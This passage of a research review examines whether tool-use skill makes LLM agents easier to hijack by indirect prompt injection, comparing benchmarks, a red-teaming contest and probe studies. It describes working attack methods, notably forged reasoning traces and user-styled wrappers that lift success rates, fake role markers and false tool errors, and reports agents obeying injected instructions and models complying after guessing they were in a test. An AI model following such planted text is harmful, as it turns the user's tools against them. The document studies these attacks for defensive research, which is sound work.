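Some of the link between tool-use skill and attack success may exist only because skilled models finish more of the attacks they start. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its benign utility gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If models carried out the attacker's tasks exactly as reliably as the user's, the result would be the share of runs in which the model adopted the attacker's goal.

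For the original Qwen3 models, the ratio hardly changes with size. It is 0.39 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.38 at 4 billion, 0.41 at 8 billion and 0.45 at 32 billion, although the attack success rate more than quadruples. The larger Qwen3 models may therefore be little more likely than the smaller ones to attempt an injected task, and just better at completing it. Across the three 4-billion versions, the attack success rate rises with each version, but the ratio falls from 0.38 to 0.27 to 0.23. The ratio for Qwen3.5-9B is 0.13.

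Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between benign utility and this ratio is about −0.02, effectively zero. The method is too crude to settle whether this explains the whole trend. Dividing by benign utility automatically pushes the correlation down. The attacker's goals are also often simpler than the user's tasks, so a weak model probably carries them out more often than its benign utility suggests, and the ratio then overstates how readily weak models follow injections.

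The Gemma 4 models don't fit the explanation either. From Gemma-4-E2B to Gemma-4-12B, benign utility roughly doubled, while the number of successful attacks rose from 6 to 357. The ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.47. Gemma-4-E2B completed 38.5% of the user's tasks under attack, so it was able to use the tools. Something other than poor tool use kept it from carrying out the attacker's instructions, or made the 12B model much more likely to carry them out.

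### Limits of the AgentDojo runs

The skill and vulnerability scores in these results come from the same benchmark, which alone can make them correlate. If AgentDojo's tools or message format happen to suit a model, it will do well at both the user's and the attacker's tasks. If the software that extracts tool calls often misreads a model's output, both scores drop. A model also can't obey an injection if it never opens the file containing it.

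Xu and colleagues also ran each model once, without random sampling and with "thinking" mode turned off, so the models did not write out their reasoning before answering. Several of the models would normally use this mode, and we can't tell from these runs whether it would help Gemma-4-12B notice that an instruction came from an e-mail.

All the rates in the table come from a single static attack. On eight of the models, the researchers tried a second one that also names the tools the attacker wants called. It succeeded about as often, in 1,304 of 7,432 attempts compared with 1,258 for the standard attack. But two attacks designed to get around the researchers' own defence succeeded far more often than either of these against undefended agents. One asks the agent to open a web address and succeeded in 85 of 168 runs (51%). The other plants a false record and succeeded in 49 of 104 (47%).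 These two attacks ran on a selection of tasks that suited them, so their rates are not directly comparable with the standard attack's 17%. Still, even a weak model can open a link, which takes one call to a tool that only reads data. Attackers who choose easy goals may therefore succeed against weak models much more often than the table suggests.

### A different order at the command line

Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on INFUSE, in which the agent has to work by typing commands. They compared the share of runs in which their judge found the agent compromised with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning. Models with better exam scores were compromised slightly less often, but the correlation (−0.28) is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Exam scores account for about 8% of the differences in how often models were compromised (the correlation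 squared). The plot of this comparison shows only 16 models. The missing models include GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the three with the highest task completion.

Seven of the 19 models are open-weight, and four of those are small. The table gives both of INFUSE's verdicts, one from the language model ("judged") and one from the checking programs ("verified").

| Model in INFUSE | Tasks completed without attack | Judged attack success | Verified attack success |
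|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.5% | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (larger) | 67.5% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B (larger) | 72.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (larger) | 72.5% | 20.9% | 14.6% |

Among the four small models, the better a model is at the tasks, the less often an injection compromises it on both measures, which is the reverse of AgentDojo's general trend. Llama-3.2-3B most clearly lacks both task skill and resistance to injections. It completes 17.5% of the tasks and has the third-highest judged attack success rate of all 19 models. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the larger model was safer within the Llama and Gemma families. Within Qwen, the smallest model was the safest, but it also belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

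Four models are very few, and their order may reflect improvements in safety training over time, since the Llama models are older than Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Qwen3-4B also had only 814 attacked runs, compared with 1,850 to 1,977 for each of the other three, so its mix of tasks and attacks may have been easier.

Even so, the contrast with AgentDojo is large. In Xu and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 3.6% of the time, which made it one of the hardest models to attack and far harder than either of the ordinary Qwen3-4B versions. In INFUSE it was compromised twice as often as Qwen3-4B. The tools probably explain part of this, because a model that struggles to use its tools is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions. In AgentDojo a model must write correctly structured calls to unfamiliar functions, and Llama-3.1-8B completes only about a fifth of the tasks.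 In INFUSE it only has to type a command, of a kind common in training data, and it completes 45%.

The exam measures tool-use skill indirectly, but INFUSE also records how many tasks each model completes when it is not under attack. Across the 18 models with this figure, the rank correlation between task completion and attack success is about 0.11 using the judged rate and about 0.42 using the verified rate. (Both correlations are calculated from the published results.) The models and tasks are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what counts as a successful attack. The verification programs mostly detect cases where the agent finishes the attacker's task, and skilled agents finish those tasks more often.

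The comparison is imperfect. Programs sometimes count an ordinary file change as an attack, and a skilled agent makes more changes. For GPT-5.4, the verified rate (19.6%) was even higher than the judged rate (12.6%). With 18 models, the correlation of 0.42 could also be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at whether taking more steps makes an agent more likely to be compromised. Models that took more steps on the unattacked tasks were compromised more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. The extra steps could plausibly be the cause, since an agent that reads more files has more chances to read an injection. But among runs of the same model, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised than shorter ones. The number of steps is therefore more likely to reflect some other difference between models than to cause the attacks to succeed.

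### When the attacker supplies the tools

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that skill makes agents vulnerable. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, is a common standard that lets agents find and call tools that other people run. In this benchmark, the attacker runs some of the tools and controls their names, descriptions, arguments and outputs, which is much more control than attackers have in the usual threat model for indirect injection.

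The benchmark has 2,000 attack cases of 12 types. In one type, a tool description contains an instruction to stop a certain process on the user's computer. The tool's output may instead contain a more urgent request made to look like it came from the user, or a false error message with instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get its result. A tool may also request an argument it doesn't need, such as the model's name, to test whether the agent discloses it.

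Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and found that those with better task performance were more vulnerable, which they call an inverse scaling law. They attribute it to the stronger models' better tool use and instruction-following, and note that it agrees with AgentDojo's results. In their published figures, the rank correlation between user tasks completed under attack and average attack success is about 0.75. DeepSeek-V3.1 was highest on both, with 86.4% of tasks completed and 60.9% of attacks successful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 34.1% of the tasks and had the lowest attack success rate, 19.7%.

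The results for the two Qwen3 models support the idea that skill matters more than size. In this benchmark, 47.2% of the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B and 27.1% against Qwen3-30B, but the smaller model was also better at the user's tasks, completing 51.2% of them while the larger model completed 32.5%.

The way the attacks work explains part of the correlation. The request for an unnecessary argument was the most successful single attack, with an average success rate of 76.5%. An agent falls for it just by calling the tool as its description demands, so an agent that calls tools correctly is almost bound to fail the security test. The attack closest to the payroll e-mail is what Zhang and colleagues call retrieval injection, in which a legitimate tool fetches data that contains a planted instruction. Neither of the small models ever fell for it, while the four models that completed the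 most user tasks fell for it in 30% to 75% of cases. This also fits the idea that more capable agents are easier to attack, but all the rates for this attack are multiples of 5%, so they probably rest on few cases.

GPT-5 is a clear exception to the "law". It completed 84.3% of the tasks under attack, second only to DeepSeek-V3.1, and its attack success rate of 37.2% was below average. That rate varied widely by type of attack. Outputs that impersonated the user worked 0.3% of the time, instructions in tool descriptions worked 48.9% of the time, and requests for unnecessary arguments almost always worked. A general tendency of skilled models to obey would not produce such differences. They look more like the result of training against only some kinds of attack, though the test can't confirm this.

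### Frontier models and human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models for $40,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's response and try again, which was not possible in any of the attacks discussed so far. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

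Each scenario began mid-conversation, just before the agent read a tool output, file or web page containing the attacker's text. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. To succeed, the attacker generally had to make the agent take that action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an e-mail about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants saw the models under random names, so that the models' reputations couldn't affect which ones they attacked.

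Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They look low next to AgentDojo's because the denominator includes every failed attempt participants made while developing a working attack. Participants eventually found working attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Dziemian and colleagues measured capability with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across 13 models, scores had a correlation of −0.31 with attack success, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. Within the Claude family, the more capable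 models were somewhat safer, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from largest to smallest.

They then took 2,679 of the attacks that had succeeded on at least one model and ran them on all 13 models and two additional ones, so each of the original 13 also faced attacks that had already worked on it in the competition. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. The figure was 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model had an advantage because none of the attacks had been written against it, but a drop of that size suggests that a developer can improve resistance considerably from one generation to the next. Thinking may also help, since 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without it.

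These results provide little direct evidence about small models, because the smallest open-weight model in the competition has 70 billion parameters. But they do show what happens when lack of skill is not an obstacle, since all 13 models can mark an e-mail as read and the scenario shows them the injection whether or not they would have found it. Differences in attack success then come mainly from how readily a model complies with the attacker, and general capability predicts those differences poorly.

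Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has since launched a public tracker of AI safety tests. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

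These figures are higher than single-attempt rates would be because they cover up to 15 attacks. If the attempts were independent, 94.3% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 17% for a single one, which is close to the average of Xu and colleagues' undefended models, and 2.3% would correspond to less than 0.2%. The worst open model's rate would still be about a hundred times the best closed model's. Neither report compares the injection results with tool-use scores, so the tracker can't show whether the open models are more vulnerable because of their skill, their training or the lack of a provider's filters.

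### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if skill affects attack success only up to a point. A model that can barely use its tools can rarely carry out an attacker's task, so among weak models each gain in skill makes attacks more likely to succeed. Once a model can reliably complete the task, more skill barely changes the success rate, and the outcome depends on whether the model adopts the attacker's goal.

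The 15 models on AgentDojo fit this explanation quite well. The rank correlation between benign utility and attack success is about 0.54 among the seven models with benign utility below 60%, and about −0.15 among the eight above 60%. The overall correlation of 0.62 comes from the weaker models and from the gap between the two groups. Among models that are good enough to use, there is no sign that more skill means more successful attacks. These results are a reason to take the explanation seriously, but they don't test it, because correlations from seven or eight models are very unreliable and the 60% cut-off is arbitrary.

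It would also explain why the frontier models in the competition showed no clear link, and why counting only finished attacks strengthens the link in INFUSE. It doesn't explain why the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model is far easier to attack than smaller models in its family, even after a generous allowance for skill. Nor does it explain why Zhang and colleagues found a strong link among models that include several very capable ones, though some attacks in their benchmark succeed through correct tool use itself.

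The studies disagree partly because they use "capability" to mean different things. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, and a model that does well on them can still write poor tool calls. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured tool use itself, but on the same tasks as the attacks. None of the four studies took its skill scores from a separate tool-use benchmark such as the Berkeley leaderboard or τ-bench. Comparing such scores with injection resistance across many small models, and recording how often each model starts on the attacker's task, would separate skill from obedience much better than these correlations can.

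## Why does tool-use skill not bring resistance?

Tool-use benchmarks mostly measure whether a model writes correct tool calls, which is a different ability from deciding whether to follow an instruction, so being good at tool use might not help an agent resist injections. A competent agent might obey a stranger's e-mail for several reasons. Models may judge who wrote a text by how it reads. Useful tool output often contains instructions the agent should follow, so a good agent can't ignore them all. The ability to follow instructions found in text may grow with capability. Skilled agents may also read more of the material in which attackers hide instructions.

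### Guessing the speaker from the style

Ye and colleagues give the most detailed explanation and call the problem role confusion. They argue that models judge where a text came from by cues such as sentence structure, word choice or a plain statement that it comes from the user, and don't reliably use the chat template's role markers. An attacker can write these cues into the text, even though the harness controls the markers.

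To test this, Ye and colleagues had to measure which role a model internally assigns to a text. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, that represents what the model has computed about the token so far. The researchers trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to identify the role from these activations. For training data, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the same passages appear under every role in the resulting 1,250 sequences, the probe can learn only the effect of the markers. In ordinary conversations, user messages both carry the user's marker and sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognize the writing style instead.

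For an activation h, the probe gives the probability of role r as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) ÷ Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where w_r and b_r are numbers fitted in training and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability of the user role is the token's "Userness", and the other roles have matching scores.

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. The probe gave the model's reasoning a score of 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's. The probe responded to style, even though it had been trained only to detect markers.

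In a second test, closer to indirect injection, Ye and colleagues marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. This had a small effect on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Average Userness was between 84% and nearly 100% under the correct marker and between 76% and 88% under the tool marker, where the tool score never exceeded 20%.

The next experiments measured behaviour instead of activations. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and generally act on its conclusions. The researchers had another language model forge such reasoning, arguing that a forbidden request was allowed, and placed it in user messages or web pages. Across six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests, this succeeded about 60% of the time on average, while the requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. In a separate test, an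 agent had to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injection worked in at most 2% of runs, except on gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Justifications based on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When a language model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose but kept the argument, success on the harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%, and the text's average score on the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. Even replacing one common two-word phrase reduced success to 42%.

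For ordinary injections, the researchers ran 1,000 attacks on gpt-oss-20b with a fixed command and 212 different wrappers around it. Some wrappers claimed that the command came from the user, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and others claimed that it came from a tool. Among the commands with the lowest Userness, 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 70% among those with the highest. A logistic regression separates Userness from the role that the wrapper claims:

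log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it claims to be the user) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool).

An increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies an attack's odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. In the baseline case, where the wrapper claims to be the assistant, the predicted success rate rises from about 17% at a Userness of 0.1 to about 70% at 0.5. Userness therefore helps predict which attacks work even among wrappers that claim the same role.

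The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style affects success, since the argument stayed the same. Wording also mattered in a smaller experiment on GPT-4o-mini in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). A plain instruction with no justification succeeded in 5 of 20 scenarios, while one that announced a new operating mode succeeded in 15. Rashidi compared each of these only with a third wording, which claimed authority, and found no significant differences. Comparing the two extremes directly gives a p-value of about 0.004, but choosing the most different pair after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

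In the role-confusion account, the last step, from the internal role score to the model's behaviour, is still only a correlation. Ye and colleagues changed the text and measured the activations, but never changed the activations while keeping the text fixed. A wrapper that raises Userness might also make a command more noticeable, which could be why the attack works. The probe also can't show that a model has lost track of the true source. User-like style and user markers push the activation in a similar direction, but the model could still represent the marker elsewhere and fail to act on it. It would then be failing to obey the marker rather than failing to detect it, and the remedy might be different.

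If the role-confusion explanation is right, practice with tools wouldn't fix the problem, because a text's style and its role marker nearly always agree in ordinary training conversations. A model can therefore learn to complete tasks without learning which to trust when they conflict. Resistance would then come mostly from recognising familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues argue it does today.

Other researchers have adapted role probes to one Qwen and one Gemma model, measuring how strongly untrusted text resembled system text (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026). When used to detect injections, the scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper calls this part of its work exploratory and doesn't test whether role confusion causes attacks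 to succeed.

### When the agent should follow what it reads

An agent that always knew the source of every sentence could still follow an injected instruction. For example, a user might ask it to complete all the tasks on a to-do list stored on a web page. The agent knows the list is tool output, but the user has asked it to follow the list. If an attacker can add a line to the page, the agent can't tell from the role marker which line the attacker added, because every line is marked as tool output.

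Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, looked at whether requests like this are more dangerous. They sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand into three groups:

- fully specified requests, which give the action and all its details, such as a change of address that includes the new address
- requests that give the action but leave details to the content, such as paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file
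- action-open requests, which leave the action itself to the content, such as the to-do list

With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%. The attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time overall, too rarely to show much of a pattern.

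AutoDojo also generates adaptive attacks. It gives a language model a ranked list of earlier injections with the number of times each one succeeded. The model suggests why they worked or failed and writes a new injection, which AutoDojo tries on the agent. AutoDojo repeats this for six rounds. The attacker can't see the agent's weights or find out which defence the agent uses.

These attacks help explain why open-ended requests are dangerous. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions in tool output, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks. It let through 54.2% for action-open requests and 17.3% for fully specified ones. Ma and colleagues explain that an injection can look like ordinary data when the user has left the choice of action to the content. For example, an attacker can add an item to a to-do list without telling the agent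 to ignore anything.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is only a correlation. The three groups contain different tasks, which may also differ in their tools, their length and how much text the attacker controls. A better test would keep the task and the injection fixed and vary only the request, for example by asking the agent to pay a bill in one version and giving it the amount and payee in the other. The samples may also be small, since all the action-open rates quoted here are multiples of 1/24 and each may rest on as few as 24 cases.

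In INFUSE, GPT-5 tended to treat injected instructions as requirements of the task, possibly for a similar reason. This is reasonable in software work, where a project's instructions may tell the agent to install a package or set a configuration value before anything will run. An agent that refused all such steps would be safe but not very useful, and some defences do make agents ignore legitimate guidance.

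The evidence for GPT-5's habit is thin, because Nguyen and colleagues inferred it from reading runs and don't report how many fit the description. The habit also can't be an unavoidable result of skill, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each completed 92.5% of the tasks without an attack, but the judge found GPT-5 compromised about twice as often. The difference was smaller according to the checking programs. An agent can apparently get better at telling a real requirement from a planted one without getting worse at the work, though the comparison doesn't show how OpenAI achieved this.

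### Following instructions as a skill

Before language models commonly ran as agents, there was some evidence that better models could be easier to inject. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Prompt Injection was one of the 11 winning entries.

In this task, the model repeats sentences or corrects their capitalization. The prompt gives a few worked examples and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the sentences that come after. The last sentence contains an instruction, which the model should treat like any other sentence. On a sample of the 1,000 examples, people's answers always agreed with the intended ones.

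The contest measured the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation, so a perfect loss is zero. The smallest models had a high loss, probably because they couldn't do the copying task. The loss fell as training compute increased to about 10^21 arithmetic operations, then rose again in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first learned to follow the pattern in the examples and later became good enough at following instructions to obey the injected one. Some of the models with the highest loss at large scales had been further trained to be helpful or follow instructions, which fits this explanation.

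That turning point is low by current standards. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, 24 times the level at which the trend reversed. A small model today can therefore have used far more training compute than the small models in the contest.

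The result is mainly of historical interest, however, because most of the models had no training in following instructions, and none used tools or had a separate role for tool output. The loss can also rise without any change in behaviour. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the model is unlikely to give the right continuation in either case. The explanation based on instruction-following is a suggestion drawn from comparing models, not from an experiment that changed this ability alone. The trend may not continue, since developers can train newer models to follow the user's instructions and disregard those in tool output.

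### Reaching the injection

An agent has to read an injection before it can adopt the attacker's goal, so the earlier formula for the attack success rate needs a third factor:

attack success rate = P(agent reads the injection) × P(adopts the goal, given that it reads it) × P(carries it out, given that it adopts it).

Tool-use skill can increase the first factor as well as the last. A thorough agent encounters an injection in the third file that an agent would miss if it gave up after one search.

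Rashidi tested how much the depth of an injection matters, meaning which tool call in the run returns it. The experiment had 20 scenarios, each with a task that takes three tool calls in a fixed order. Within each scenario, the attack stayed the same and only its depth changed. Against GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero after that. Most of the fall happened because the agent stopped before it reached the injection:

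| Tool call with the injection | Runs that got that far (of 20) | Successful attacks | Success among runs that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, also falls with depth. The agent may become harder to divert once it is well into the task, but seven runs are far too few to show this. The difference between 67% and 29% could easily be due to chance. The fourth and fifth calls were outside the planned three-call sequence, so an agent doing only its job had no reason to make them.

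Depth therefore has a causal effect on attack success in this experiment, mainly through exposure. Rashidi didn't vary skill, so this doesn't prove that attacks succeed more often against skilled agents because those agents read more. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted at every depth, but partly because it sometimes answered without calling any tools. The number of steps made no difference among INFUSE runs of the same model, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent opened the file that contained the attack.

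Position also matters within the text a model reads. Injections near the end of a tool output worked best in the first AgentDojo tests. Ye and colleagues found a different effect at the beginning of the context, where system prompts normally go. In gpt-oss-20b, the earliest tokens scored close to 100% as system text even without markers, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A correctly marked system prompt placed 100 tokens into a conversation scored only about 5%.

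They then tested 160 prompts in which the system's instruction conflicted with the user's. The balance between the system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on token counts. This suggests that a standing rule against obeying e-mails might have less influence if the harness adds it late in the context. However, this inference comes from one 20-billion-parameter model, and the experiment tested conflicts with the user rather than with tool output.

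### Evidence from small models

The experiments on forged reasoning, open-ended requests and depth did not include any small open-weight models. For these models, the evidence is patchier.

An informal, unreviewed experiment posted on a web forum tested 42 models with between 1.5 and 675 billion parameters, including several small ones. In most trials, the tool output contained an extra instruction to write a harmless code word. Models complied in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%) when they could also answer the user's question, but in 33 of 96 (34.4%) when they had to abandon it. This fits the idea that agents accept injected instructions more readily when these look compatible with the user's task, as GPT-5 seems to do in INFUSE.

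The 88.5% figure needs caution, however. At six trials per model, its 96 trials make 16 models, which matches the experiment's group of large models, so the figure probably doesn't apply to small ones. The scoring counted any reply that included the code word without a warning as a success, and the successful instruction asked for almost exactly that. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test and guessed that they were supposed to comply. When the attacker wanted a fraudulent refund, which required a real tool call, only 34 of 144 attempts succeeded.

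The same experiment also tests the strongest version of the role-confusion argument. Claude Opus 5 ignored an instruction in tool output in all six trials and followed the same words in a user message in all six, so the role marker clearly affected its behavior. When the tool output also contained imitation role markers, the model complied in 33% to 83% of trials, depending on the format. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters resisted every attack, while the largest model failed 80 of 90 trials. One small model's success is limited evidence, but it shows that resistance doesn't require hundreds of billions of parameters.

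Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence on small models because they changed one thing and measured the result. They put text labels around everything the agent read to identify the kind of source it came from. They tested the labels on five models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, using 20 attacks on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Without labels, the average judged attack success rate was 58.2%. The labels reduced that average by 32.5 percentage points, and the rate fell for all five models.

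This is causal evidence that information about the source can change what small models do, so they don't always ignore it. It doesn't contradict role confusion, because the labels are also text, and an attacker who knew their format could try to imitate them. The researchers also reworded the tool output, which might help if style were the main cause. Rewording reduced attack success by 16.3 points on average but increased it slightly for two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. The test isn't decisive, since a reworded command can still sound like it came from a user.

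Open weights allow a more direct test. Researchers could take a model such as Qwen3-4B, leave an injected e-mail unchanged, and shift the model's activations towards or away from the user role. If this changed how often the model followed the injected instruction without changing its tool-use skill, it would provide the causal evidence for role confusion that is now missing.

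## Does training for tool use make a model easier to inject?

No published experiment appears to have measured injection success in one small model before and after tool-use training with no attacker in the training data. Comparing successive Qwen versions can't isolate the effect of that training, because a developer changes far more than the tool-use training between releases. The closest experiments show that training on harmless agent tasks can make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests. But those requests come from the user, not from injected text, and part of the increase only reflects the model's greater skill.

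### How small models learn to use tools

Tool-use training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct tool calls from example records. Larger language models write many of these records in automated pipelines such as ToolACE and APIGen. In *Small Models, Big Tasks*, Kavathekar and colleagues used a dataset of 60,000 records from the software company Salesforce. Each record contains a user's query, descriptions of the available tools, and the correct call. If a query asks for the shortest flight from New York to London on 15 January, the correct call names the right function and fills in the cities and the date.

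Let H be everything in the model's context and a the recorded call. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −log P(a | H),

where P(a | H) is the probability that the model gives to that call. In longer tasks, H also includes the earlier calls and their outputs, and each step adds its own loss.

Much of what this stage teaches is how to format tool calls. With no examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B wrote machine-readable calls 7.3% of the time before training on 55,000 of the records and 99.4% of the time afterward. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, went from 0% to 99.6%. Three other small models still wrote no machine-readable calls after the same training.

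Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts whole tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained models this way to answer questions by searching. The model writes a query, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and gives an answer. Its reward depends on whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer and whether the attempt follows the required format. Training maximises

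average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model).

The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the price of moving.

### What the training leaves out

None of these examples contains an attack. The Salesforce records contain no tool output, so a model trained on them gets no practice reading text from third parties. A search model reads a lot of third-party text, but only ordinary passages that nobody wrote to divert an agent.

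Training on clean tasks does not reward resistance to injection. If two models behave identically on those tasks, they have the same loss and earn the same reward on every training example, even if one obeys injected instructions and the other ignores them. The KL term does little to preserve existing resistance, because it compares the new and original models only on text from the training tasks. Any change in resistance is therefore a side effect of changes that training makes for other reasons.

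Training for tool use could make a model easier or harder to inject, and reasoning alone can't show which effect is larger. Practice in finishing the user's task might make a model harder to distract, but good agents also learn to act on what tools return. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes an agent that tried to change a patient's prescription without specifying which document to update. The tool returned an error because it needed a document ID, and the agent looked one up. Training on successful tasks encourages this behavior, and an attacker can write a false error message that looks much the same.

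### The direct evidence

In 2024, Zhan and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned agents built on OpenAI's models. The prompted agents received tool instructions in their prompts and wrote their tool calls as ordinary text. The fine-tuned agents used versions of the models that OpenAI had trained to call functions. For GPT-3.5, the attack success rate was 23.7% with prompting and 3.8% with fine-tuning. For GPT-4, it was 23.6% with prompting and 6.6% with fine-tuning.

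In terms of the earlier decomposition of attack success, the fine-tuned agents adopted the attacker's goal less often. Clumsiness doesn't explain their lower rates, because in the data-theft cases both agents sent the data to the attacker every time they had fetched it. They fetched it less often than the prompted versions did (10.1% of the time compared with 32.7% for GPT-4, and 5.7% compared with 37.6% for GPT-3.5). One fine-tuned agent, asked for a note about a budget, read out an injected instruction about a smart lock as if it were the text of the note.

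This is encouraging, but the evidence is old and comes from only two models, both closed. OpenAI may have trained them to resist injections as well as to call functions. The two kinds of agent also received tool output in different formats, which could have affected how easy it was to distinguish from the user's request. Zhan and colleagues left out small open models with tool-use training because the few that existed performed too poorly.

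Kavathekar and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made small models more robust to prompt injection, but their injections were strings of random characters, not instructions. With a few examples in the prompt, adding these characters lowered DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 55.7% to 42.9%. After fine-tuning, adding them lowered it only from 85.4% to 84.0%. The model had learned to write correct calls despite the noise, but this isn't evidence that it would ignore an injected instruction.

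Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, come closest to the missing experiment. They started with records of successful tool use and inserted an injection into each tool output with a probability of one half. They then trained small models to make the original, correct call anyway, after a passage of reasoning about why the injected instruction was a bad idea. The data contained 3,698 task records built from 402 user tasks and 38 attacker goals. On AgentDojo, the models changed as follows:

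| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% → 37.1% | 23.1% → 29.1% | 7.6% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 50.5% | 50.6% → 49.2% | 10.9% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8% → 51.5% | 50.5% → 46.7% | 17.0% → 1.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B got better at the user's tasks and harder to attack, so a gain in tool-use skill doesn't have to bring more successful attacks. The two Qwen models lost some skill, but their benign utility fell by about an eighth and a seventh, far too little to explain why attack success fell by more than nine tenths. The changes in benign utility are less certain than those in attack success, because they amount to only seven to nine of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

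But these models were also trained to ignore injections throughout. Wang and colleagues didn't train another copy on the same records without the attacks, so their results don't isolate the effect of the tool-use training.

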